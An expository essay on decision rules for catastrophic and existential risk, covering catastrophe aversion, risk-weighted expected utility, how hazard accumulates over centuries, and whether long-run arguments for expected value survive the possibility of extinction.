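The main objection is that this extra weight can increase the expected number of deaths. A government that minimises the expected square of the number of deaths would prefer 150 certain deaths to a 1% chance of 2,000, even though the gamble involves only 20 expected deaths, because 150² is 22,500 and 0.01 × 2,000² is 40,000.

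The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends extra weight for very large disasters. He compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths, and argues that losing about two-thirds of the American population would be more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people. His argument is a reason to count further effects, such as the collapse of institutions, as part of the loss. Once those effects are counted, it gives no reason to add another penalty for the deaths happening together.

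### What people prefer

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of how people choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen indicate catastrophe acceptance, three indicate aversion, and three are mixed. In one of these studies, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground. 20% thought the deaths would be worse in a single accident, and 67% in separate accidents.

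Some of the apparent acceptance may reflect a concern for fairness. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders susceptible to a fatal disease, and a limited supply of serum. If everyone received the same dose, each would have an independent 10% chance of dying. If only the 50 northerners received serum, each northerner would have a 5% chance and each southerner a 15% chance. Both options mean ten expected deaths, but equal doses produce slightly more variation in the total. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses. Across the problems in the study, people's preferences matched their judgements of fairness almost perfectly, so they may not have cared about the variation.

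The wording of a question also strongly affects people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the question described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. When it described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

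People may also react differently to different hazards. One of the studies that found aversion was about nuclear accidents, over which individuals have little control, while Rheinberger's own research on road accidents found acceptance. All the choices about lives were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Some researchers think that people become numb to large numbers of deaths. If so, people's failure to give a large disaster extra weight is weak evidence of whether it deserves any.

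### Keeney's conflict with equality

Keeney showed that avoiding large disasters can conflict with sharing risk equally. Consider one northern and one southern islander. With equal doses, each has a 10% chance of dying, so the probability that both die is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With unequal doses, their chances are 5% and 15%, so the probability that both die is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way. Sharing the risk equally raises the probability of two deaths but lowers the probability of at least one, from 19.25% to 19%.

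In this case the probability rule and equality give the same ranking, and catastrophe aversion gives the opposite one. The same is true for any two independent risks with a fixed sum, because their product is greatest when they are equal.

Keeney's result assumes that the risks are independent. If we can arrange for exactly one of two people to die, each with a 50% chance, a double death is impossible. This arrangement satisfies both catastrophe aversion and a concern for equal chances. But it guarantees that one person dies while the other lives, and someone who wants equal outcomes as well as equal chances would prefer that both live or both die.

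Standard measures of social welfare don't depend on whether deaths happen together. Suppose there are two people, and each has a utility of 1 if they survive and 0 if they die. An even chance that both live or both die has an expected total utility of 1, the same as the certainty that exactly one lives. Rheinberger and Treich discuss a formula by Bommier and Zuber that can distinguish the two cases. With one setting of the formula, two survivors are worth 1.5, one is worth 1, and none is worth 0. The shared fate then has an expected value of 0.75, which is less than the value of 1 for one certain survivor, so the formula is catastrophe averse.

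The drawback is that the value of saving one person depends on what happens to the other. Saving one person adds 1 if the other dies but only 0.5 if the other survives. Many theorists find it hard to accept that a decision should depend on what happens to people it cannot affect.

### Peterson on the limits of aversion

Even without a concern for equality, catastrophe aversion can conflict with other reasonable requirements. In *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, Peterson (2002) lists several conditions we might want a catastrophe-averse rule to meet and shows that no rule can meet them all. He concludes that we should give up "rigid" aversion, which includes maximin and some versions of the precautionary principle. That principle calls for measures against a possible catastrophe even before scientists have fully established how it would arise.

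Stefánsson explains that if we define catastrophe by a threshold of utility, aversion to catastrophe violates principles strictly weaker than those of expected utility theory. Rejecting expected utility theory therefore does not avoid the problem.

A strict threshold can lead to poor choices. Suppose an outcome is a catastrophe if its utility is −100 or lower, and a rule always minimises the probability of catastrophe. The rule prefers a certain outcome of −99 to a gamble with a 99.9% chance of +50 and a 0.1% chance of −100, because only the gamble can result in a catastrophe, even though −100 is barely worse than −99.

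Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves similar results for two versions of that principle. These results show that precaution is difficult to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Some defenders of precaution reply that Peterson's results do not apply when probabilities are deeply uncertain or when we cannot compare the values at stake. Stewart, in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, generalises the results to cover both situations.

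Peterson considers a "non-rigid" aversion to catastrophe as an alternative. Minimising expected squared loss, for example, gives extra weight to catastrophes without setting a strict threshold. The weight of a disaster grows faster than its death toll, but a large enough ordinary benefit can still outweigh a small enough risk. However, this rule is a way of maximising expected utility. If that much aversion is enough, we can keep the ordinary decision rule and need only decide how bad large disasters are.

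### Risk-weighted expected utility

Risk-weighted expected utility differs from ordinary expected utility in how it weights probabilities. Suppose you can have 30 units for certain or a 50% chance of 100 units, and you value each unit equally. The gamble has an expected value of 50, but Pettigrew (2022) points out in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that most people would still think it permissible to take the 30.

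Risk-weighted expected utility is the utility of the worst possible outcome plus a weighted sum of the improvements at each step up to the best. Each improvement is multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that far. If r(p) equals p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is p², improvements that are unlikely to happen count for much less. A gamble with a 50% chance of utility 100, and otherwise 0, is then worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, so a certain 30 is better.

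When extinction is the worst possible outcome, this extra caution favours reducing the risk of extinction. Pettigrew's argument depends on the premise that some futures would be worse. He considers four possible futures:

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
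| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

One unit is a year of extremely happy human life. Each long future, whether wholly happy or wholly miserable, has about ten billion people alive at any time for a billion years. Misery might last that long if, for example, a small ruling group enslaved everyone else. Pettigrew assumes that the long miserable future would be as bad as the long happy one would be good, and that it is 100 times less likely.

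He then compares doing nothing with giving money to one of two imaginary charities. One charity lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other raises it by the same amount through a peaceful, painless end. The probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion. Under ordinary expected utility, preventing extinction gains about a billion units, mainly because a happy future is more likely than a miserable one.

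Risk weighting can reverse this result. If r(p) is p², the 1-in-100,000 chance of the happy future counts as 1 in 10 billion, which reduces its contribution from 10^14 units to about 10^9. The chance of avoiding the miserable future also loses weight, so the contribution of misery roughly doubles, from −10^12 to about −2 × 10^12. Raising the probability of extinction reduces the probability of every other future by about one part in 100,000. This gains roughly 20 million units by making misery less likely, and loses about 2 million from the mediocre future and 20,000 from the happy one. Hastening extinction is therefore better than doing nothing, which is better than preventing extinction.

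The conclusion reverses if the miserable future has a probability below about 1 in 100 million, with the other numbers roughly as they are. It also requires enough aversion to risk. With r(p) = p^k, preventing extinction remains the better choice until k reaches about 1.4.

Pettigrew addresses longtermists, who hold that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future. He argues that their view of what is good does not commit them to maximising expected utility, but he does not claim that we should hasten extinction. Many readers will conclude that this view of what is good, or the ethics that goes with it, must be wrong, but Pettigrew remains agnostic.

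Pettigrew also suggests two ways to decide how cautious a moral choice should be. Each person might use their own attitude to risk, or everyone might combine the attitudes of the people the choice affects, perhaps giving more weight to the cautious.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (*The Monist*, 2024), Kowalczyk and Venkatesh dispute the need to use other people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew gives the example of a lead hiker who cannot consult the others on the rope and must decide whether to climb on in bad weather for a better view. Most of us think the leader should turn back if some of the others are likely to be cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find it more natural to explain this by a duty not to impose serious risks of harm without consent. That explanation also fits the intuition that we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without knowing their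 attitude to risk.

They also raise a problem about future people, whose attitudes to risk may depend on what we do. Suppose that a child born to you now would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A different child, born ten years later, would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Whichever child you have, that child's attitude implies that you should have made the other choice, because the cautious child's attitude favours the certain life and the bold child's favours the gamble.

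Despite these objections, we might still have our own reasons to be cautious. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that caution still would not justify hastening extinction, because we could work directly against permanent totalitarianism and other causes of lasting misery. Whatever our attitude to risk, a given reduction in the probability of a miserable future is better if it makes a mediocre or happy future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely.

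A defender of Pettigrew's argument could say that threats such as totalitarianism might keep returning, whereas extinction would end them permanently. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that humanity is unlikely to go extinct voluntarily, since many people want children. An attempt to cause extinction would probably involve coercion or violence, and might make a miserable future more likely.

Their reply gives a cautious person a better option than hastening extinction, but does not show that preventing extinction is good in itself. In Pettigrew's example, with r(p) = p², lowering extinction risk is still worse than doing nothing if misery becomes more likely in proportion. But it would be better than doing nothing if the charity that prevents extinction also made misery less likely, given survival, by just one part in 100,000. A person who accepts both risk weighting and the possibility of futures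 worse than extinction therefore has reason to combine work on survival with work on improving the futures in which humanity survives.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What it minimises | Verdict on terminal risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The loss in the worst possible outcome | No guidance if every act might end in extinction | Ignores probability |
| Disaster avoidance principle | The probability of any disaster, when we know only rankings | Treats extinction and lesser disasters alike | Rankings may not identify the safer act |
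| Safety-first rule | The probability of a loss above a threshold | Minimises terminal risk if only extinction exceeds the threshold | Ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold |
| Chichilnisky's criterion | Expected loss, combined with a term for rare extremes | Little guidance if every act might end in extinction | Expected utility already responds to rare disasters |
| Catastrophe aversion | An expected loss that rises faster than deaths | Gives extinction extra weight | Can increase expected deaths and make risks less equal |
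| Risk-weighted expected utility | Expected loss, with extra weight on worse cases | Can favour extinction if some futures would be worse | The choice of risk attitude needs a justification |

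## How risk accumulates over time

A risk of extinction that seems tolerable in a single century can make extinction almost certain over a thousand centuries, because a civilisation has to survive every one of them. How quickly the total risk builds up depends on whether the risk in each century stays constant, falls, or comes from something we don't yet know about the world.

### Hazard and survival

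The hazard in a period is the probability of a terminal catastrophe in that period, given survival up to its start. If the hazards in three successive centuries are 10%, 20% and 5%, the probability of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 68.4%. In general, if the hazards are h₁, h₂ and so on, the survival probability over n periods is

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

The formula holds even if the centuries affect each other, because each century's hazard is conditional on surviving the earlier ones. If living through one crisis makes the next less likely, the later hazard is lower.

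Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The cumulative hazard is minus the natural logarithm of the survival probability:

H(n) = −ln S(n) = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − … − ln(1 − hₙ)

In the example, the three centuries contribute 0.105, 0.223 and 0.051, which add up to about 0.38, so the probability of surviving all three is e^(−0.38), or 68.4%. A small hazard contributes almost exactly its own size. A hazard of 0.01, for example, contributes −ln(0.99), which is 0.01005. Unlike a probability, the cumulative hazard can exceed 1, and a value of 3 means a survival probability of about 5%. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on the risk of falls, gives the continuous-time version, in which the hazard is a rate, the cumulative hazard H is the area under its curve, and the survival probability is S = e^(−H).

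### The tie between constant hazards

Suppose one policy would keep the hazard at 1% a century for ever, and another would keep it at 0.1%.

| Centuries | Chance of extinction at 1% a century | Chance of extinction at 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

The two policies tie whether we minimise the probability that extinction ever happens or the expected number of extinctions, since both quantities are 1 under either policy. But the expected number of full centuries survived is (1 − h)/h, where h is the constant risk of extinction per century. This is 99 under the first policy and 999 under the second.

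Over unlimited time, hazards with very different constant annual rates still tie, because each makes a failure certain. Hellman, writing about nuclear deterrence, contrasts a failure rate of 1% a year with one of 1 in 100 million a year, which he considers acceptable and which is comparable to the rate of extinction-level asteroid impacts. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through an 80-year life without a failure is 0.99^80, or about 45%.

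We could break the tie by setting a deadline, but the result then depends on which deadline we choose. The second policy looks much safer with a deadline of 1,000 centuries, but with 10,000 centuries the chance of extinction is above 99.99% under both. Comparing the expected length of survival avoids this problem, though it is a different rule.

The same difficulty arises in real choices if some danger never goes away. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the hazard from natural dangers is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Any constant natural hazard, however small, makes extinction certain eventually. They therefore ask only whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe of its own making. The word "premature" in definitions of existential catastrophe serves a similar purpose.

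### How fast the hazard has to fall

Permanent survival has a positive probability only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough. As long as every hazard is below 1, the fall is fast enough exactly when the hazards add up to a finite total over unlimited time.

Because −ln(1 − h) is never less than h, if the hazards sum to infinity, the cumulative hazard is also infinite and the survival probability falls to zero. If their sum is finite, the hazards must eventually stay below one-half, where −ln(1 − h) is at most 1.4h, so the cumulative hazard is also finite.

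Two sequences show the difference. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of surviving n periods is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

The survival probability shrinks to zero, even though the hazard does too. If the hazards are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is about 0.64, and the survival probability never falls below one-half.

Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, applies similar reasoning to Ord's idea of "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Aird takes this to require that the risk per year either keeps trending downwards or is extremely low and roughly stable. A stable annual risk can be low enough to keep the total risk low over any given period, but not over unlimited time. A downward trend can also be too slow to keep the total low, as the first sequence shows. Aird's one-sentence definition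 is closer to the mathematical condition, because it requires the total risk across all time to be low.

Risk might keep falling even if each generation made only a constant effort. *What is existential security?* gives the example of institutions for managing existential risk, which could keep helping in later periods. Humanity might also reach a technological ceiling, after which no new dangers would appear.

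Making backups is another way to reduce the hazard. *Survival Strategies* (2008) considers data stored on hard drives that each have a 50% chance of surviving a year. If the owner has one drive in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, all failing independently, the chance of losing every copy in a year is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. These hazards add up to 1, and the data have a 29% chance of lasting for ever. This result depends on the drives failing independently. If a fire or a software fault had even a constant 0.1% chance each year of destroying every copy at once, the data would be certain to be lost eventually.

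### Nuclear war and the coin-flip argument

The same arithmetic applies to the first occurrence of any event, including a nuclear war that humanity might survive. Supporters of abolishing nuclear weapons often compare the risk to flipping a coin, which has a 99.9% chance of landing heads at least once in ten flips. As the political scientist Joseph Nye presents their argument in *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022), a 1% chance of nuclear war in 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years. The correct figure is about 87%, because 8,000 years contains 200 periods of 40 years and 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87. The probability would reach 99% after about 18,300 years.

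Nye objects that human interactions are more like loaded dice than coin flips, because what happens on one throw can change the odds on the next. He thinks nuclear war was less likely in 1963 than in 1962 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962. This is a good reason to doubt that the hazard is constant, but it doesn't show that the total risk is small. One crisis can also make the next more dangerous, and a hazard that fell after 1962 could rise again.

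He then quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year, and each year we reduce it to 80% of the previous year's level, the hazards add up to

1% + 0.8% + 0.64% + … = 1%/(1 − 0.8) = 5%

The exact probability that a nuclear war ever happens is about 4.9%, slightly less than the sum. A 1% annual risk that halved every year would add up to only 2%, even though, as the abolitionists point out, the risk in any given year would never reach zero.

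*Survival Strategies* expresses such totals as "years at risk", the number of years at the starting level that would carry as much risk as the whole future. Garwin's case has five years at risk. Nearly nine-tenths of the danger comes in the first ten years, so his result depends mainly on rapid early progress. If the hazard fell by only 1% a year, there would be 100 years at risk, and the probability of nuclear war would be about 63%.

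### Thorstad's Simple Model

A constant hazard also limits how much we can gain by making a single century safer. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes up a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which he calls the Simple Model. It assumes that each century humanity survives is worth v, that the hazard is r in every century, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

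V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a hazard of 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a hazard of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose an act removes a fraction f of this century's hazard and doesn't affect later ones. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces a future worth V, which together come to v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The act raises the probability of reaching that outcome by fr, so its value is

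fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of value, whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the expected future being protected. Even eliminating this century's risk altogether gains only one century's worth of value.

Halving a large risk may be harder than halving a small one, so we can also compare reductions of the same number of percentage points. Such a reduction is worth less when the hazard is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v when the hazard is 0.2%, but 0.005v when it is 20%. On the Simple Model, then, a very high existential risk either makes no difference to the case for giving it overwhelming priority or weakens that case. People who believe the risk is very high often take it as a reason for that priority.

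Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* extends the argument to futures that become more valuable over time. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the square of its number, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 49,950v when the hazard is 0.2% a century, but only 4.5v when it is 20%. Growth therefore raises the value of reducing risk much more when the hazard is low.

A lasting reduction is also worth less than we might expect. Permanently cutting the hazard from 20% to 2% per century would raise the value of the future from 4v to 49v. The gain is worth 45 centuries, which is large by ordinary standards but small compared with a future of millions of centuries. Under the probability rule, even this reduction has no value over unlimited time, because extinction remains certain.

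A commenter on an online version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* pointed out that if risk is constant, extinction is guaranteed, which sharply limits the value of preventing it. The commenter also thought a much larger population should be harder to wipe out. If so, the risk could fall as humanity grew, much as extra copies protect data. How far it fell would depend on whether the same disaster could reach everyone.

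### Small changes in total risk

Thorstad uses the difference between one century's risk and the total risk to criticise a well-known calculation by Bostrom. Bostrom supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which amounts to 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^(−8), would be worth at least 10^8 lives.

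Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that the result holds only for what he calls cumulative risk, the probability of an existential catastrophe at any time during the billion years. If the hazard is the same every century, even a 10^(−8) probability of surviving that long requires a hazard below about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million). Many of the people he criticises put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times as high. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk could therefore require an enormous reduction in every century's hazard, and we have little control over the hazard in distant centuries.

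But the reduction has to be enormous only if later hazards would otherwise be high. The probability of surviving the billion years is the probability of surviving this century multiplied by the probability of surviving all the later ones. If the second probability is 50%, lowering this century's hazard by two millionths of a percentage point achieves Bostrom's reduction. If every later century has a 20% hazard, the second probability is practically zero, and no reduction in this century's risk can achieve it. The dispute is therefore about how high the hazard will be in later centuries.

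### A dangerous period followed by safety

Thorstad thinks the best reply to his argument is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is in great danger today but will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. He attributes the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many planetary civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves and that some learn to limit its use before it is too late.

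Suppose the hazard is r for N centuries, including this one, and s in every century after that. The value of a safe future, once humanity has reached it, is v(1 − s)/s. Removing a fraction f of this century's hazard is then worth

fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and is never more than v. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, and can be much larger. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the total is:

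| Hazard after the dangerous period | Dangerous period of 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a century | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% a century | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% a century | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Under the Simple Model, the same act is worth 0.1v. The gain is far larger if the danger passes quickly and the later hazard is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should try hard to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

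Thorstad doubts the danger will pass so quickly. Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser, but he finds little explanation of how wisdom would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude. Greater unity, for instance, might lead governments to care about everyone's safety and not only their own citizens'. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so their governments would be protecting at most 20 times as many people.

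Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk from all sources. Thorstad expects that an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI able to kill everyone on Earth could probably reach nearby colonies too. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but they are many millennia away.

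### How wealth could reduce risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why the hazard might rise and then fall. In their model, better technology raises both the hazard and how much people could consume, and a planner can give up some consumption to make society safer. While people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable to them and the planner accepts the risk. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety.

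Whether the hazard falls fast enough for permanent survival to be possible depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of an extra unit by 2^γ. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, which is fast enough. If γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. This is too slow, as with the hazards 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero.

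Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, a central estimate from economics. In their illustration, the hazard is now about 0.1% a year, rises for about 25 more years, and eventually falls by about 0.4% a year. This gives a probability of permanent survival of about 65%. The decline can be much slower than Garwin's 20% a year because the initial hazard is a tenth of his.

In this model, faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk because society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. A sudden ten-year advance in technology today would raise the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanent stagnation would leave the hazard constant and make catastrophe certain. However, if γ is below 1, catastrophe is certain with or without growth, and stagnation at a low hazard could give civilisation a longer expected life than growth would.

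The 65% figure assumes a planner who balances safety against consumption correctly. Thorstad objects to this assumption in *High risk, low reward*, which discusses an earlier version of the model. He argues that each country has a reason to leave the cost of safety to others, since everyone benefits from it, and that short election cycles discourage spending on the distant future. He also objects that the earlier version treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who believe risk is high worry about new technology. The 2024 model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this avoids the second criticism.

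The model also assumes that society could always lower the hazard by keeping consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. Thorstad's example of asteroid deflection casts doubt on this, because the ability to deflect large asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to steer one towards it. If safety measures regularly created new dangers of this kind, greater wealth might not bring enough safety.

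### Repeated risks and unknown facts

Unlike the recurring dangers considered so far, some dangers arise only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, gives the example of artificial superintelligence, which might kill everyone when it first appears but might pose little risk afterwards if humanity survives the transition. If a one-off transition carries a 20% risk and there is no other danger, the probability of surviving ten centuries is 80%. Treating the 20% as a risk in each century would lower that probability to 11%. According to the reply, some risk might still persist after the transition.

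A danger may also depend on a single fact that nobody knows yet, such as whether superintelligence is possible. The reply quotes the economist Talbot Page, who wrote that in such cases "there is only one 'trial'". If the dangerous possibility is false, waiting longer does not make it more likely to be true.

A commenter on David Johnston's *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* illustrates the difference with two coins. One has heads on both sides and the other is fair. We toss the same coin repeatedly without knowing which it is, and tails means disaster. If each coin is equally likely at the start, the probability of getting through n tosses is

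1/2 + 1/2 × (1/2)^n

The chance of disaster on the first toss is 25%. If that were the hazard on every toss, the probability of surviving ten tosses would be about 6%. The actual probability is just over 50%, and it never falls below 50% however many tosses we make.

The product formula still holds, because the hazard falls as we learn about the coin, even though the coin doesn't change. After one head, the probability that the coin is safe rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after ten it is 99.9%. The hazards on successive tosses, given survival so far, are 1/4, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on, and their sum is finite.

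The probability rule can still miss an important improvement here. If we replaced the fair coin with one that lands tails only 1% of the time, the probability of eventual disaster would remain 50%. But if we had the dangerous coin, disaster would take 100 tosses on average instead of two.

Some philosophers doubt that a long record of survival is such strong evidence of safety when the disaster is extinction, because only survivors can look back at their record.

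Johnston applies the same reasoning to forecasts of nuclear war. If the probability is fixed at 5% a year, the chance of a century without nuclear war is 0.6%. If 5% is our initial estimate, and we lower it as peaceful years go by, the chance in his example is 17%. With more realistic inputs, allowing for this learning lowers the estimated probability of nuclear war within a century from 76% to 57%.

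Even with learning, the total risk can reach 100%. If we start by treating every yearly rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, the probability of surviving n years is 1/(n + 1). The yearly hazards are then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and disaster is eventually certain. It is not certain in the two-coin example because there is a 50% chance that the hazard is exactly zero. Even after a long record of survival, it is hard to distinguish a hazard of zero from a very small one. Someone who faced a one-in-a-million risk on each toss would still have a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand tosses.

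Uncertainty about the annual risk can make long-term survival much more likely than a single best estimate suggests. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which implies less than a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this risk is at least ten times too high. If we consider 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely, the probability of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Using the average of the two rates, 0.055%, would give only 0.4%.

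The same uncertainty weakens Thorstad's argument that reducing existential risk has only modest value. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, which it describes as a subjective judgement. If there is a 5% chance that humanity will be safe for ten million centuries after surviving this one, cutting this century's hazard from 20% to 18% gains at least 0.05 × 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 centuries' worth of value, compared with a tenth of a century under the Simple Model. The prospect of safety would add no more than another tenth of a century only if its probability were at most one in two million. Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, wealth and space settlement are reasons to think that lasting safety is unlikely, but they do not justify so low a probability.

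## Whether long-run arguments apply when the long run can end

People often justify maximising expected value by saying that gains and losses average out over many choices. But a terminal catastrophe can end the series of choices before they average out.

### The averaging argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of argument for maximising expected utility. One is that it is a profitable policy in the long term, and the other is that it follows from conditions on rational preference. Only the first depends on repetition.

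Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, illustrates the long-run argument with two charities. Donating $50 to the first is certain to cure one person of blindness. Donating $50 to the second has a 1% chance of curing 101 people and otherwise cures nobody. The gamble has the higher expected value, 1.01 cures instead of 1, but many donors would still choose the certain cure. If a donor makes this choice thousands of times, however, the total number of cures from the gambles is likely to be fairly close to its expected value, which seems to remove the reason for caution.

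Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

- The same choice, or a similar one, comes up many times.
- The results of different rounds are independent.
- The results add up, and only the total matters.
- Every round takes place, whatever happened in the earlier ones.
- In each round, the chooser should take the option that belongs to the best plan for the whole series.

Given the first four premises, the law of large numbers implies that the average result per round almost certainly approaches the expected value. The option with the higher expected value therefore almost certainly produces the larger total in a long enough series. The last premise then implies that it is also the right option in each round. The blog post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* considers extending this conclusion to less ordinary choices by arguing that the same principle should govern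 every case.

Wilkinson calls the last premise "resolute choice" and considers it somewhat controversial. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that if people are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action, risk-weighted expected utility recommends almost the same choices as ordinary expected utility.

The long run may have to be very long, though. If the donor uses risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p², the gambles become better than the certain cures only if the donor will make the choice about 320,000 times, which would take almost 900 years at one donation a day. (Wilkinson gives 11 times, but for 11 choices the formula values the gambles at about 1.1 cures and the certain option at 11.)

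Repeating a bet makes the average result more predictable, but it also increases the largest possible loss. Whelan (2024) considers expected-utility maximisers who become less averse to risk as they grow richer. Such people should refuse a whole set of favourable bets if their wealth is below a certain level, and this level rises with the number of bets. Someone may therefore be rich enough to accept one bet but not a hundred.

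### How extinction breaks the argument

Long-run arguments assume that every round takes place, which is false if a catastrophe can end the sequence. Suppose a civilisation can last for up to 100 centuries. In each century it chooses between a safe policy worth 1 and a risky policy worth 1.5, which carries a 10% chance of extinction before the benefits arrive. The risky policy has an expected value of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 in the first century, so it looks 35% better. But always choosing it gives an expected total of only 1.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰⁰), or about 13.5, compared with 100 under the safe policy. The one-century calculation leaves out the value of the later centuries that would be lost to extinction.

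We can correct this by calculating the expected value of the whole future, which clearly favours the safe policy here. But the averaging argument does not support this calculation, because humanity has only one future and its outcomes cannot average out over repeated trials. The calculation may still be right, but it needs a different justification.

Wilkinson finds exceptions to long-run arguments even when nothing ends the series of choices. Cautious theories can still give different verdicts from expected value when two options have equal expected values, the stakes are particularly high, the chooser has certain attitudes to risk, or the chooser is near the end of their life. A choice that risks extinction has very high stakes and could be the last one anybody makes.

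### A defence that needs no repetition

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions ranks gambles by their expected utility, for some utility function:

- Completeness: of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
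- Independence: if A is better than B, then replacing B with A as a possible prize improves any gamble.

None of these conditions depends on how many choices a person will face. They require a person's choices in different situations to be consistent with each other, even if most of the situations are imaginary. The online essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* notes that this makes some sense for lotteries with small prizes, because researchers could run ten laboratory sessions with different choices. They could not do this with human survival as the prize.

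Continuity matters most when one of the outcomes is extinction. Let A be a slightly richer world, B the present world and C extinction. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of extinction would be worth taking for the extra wealth. Anyone who would refuse every such risk, however small, rejects continuity, so the theorem does not apply to them.

In *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses consistency between choices to defend acts that will probably achieve nothing. He compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Suppose the gamble is a draw from an urn of 100 balls, and all 1,000 people live if ball 1 comes up. Saving Bob, one of the 1,000, on ball 2 instead would be neither better nor worse, because the two balls are equally likely. We can keep moving people this way until each ball saves ten. The gamble now saves ten people for certain,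 which is better than saving one.

Carlsmith also imagines that all 1,000 are drowning and that the safe option saves one at random. Each person then has a 0.1% chance of living under the safe option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so all of them should want the gamble. He thinks a career spent preventing a 1% existential risk can be worthwhile for similar reasons, even though the catastrophe probably would not have happened anyway.

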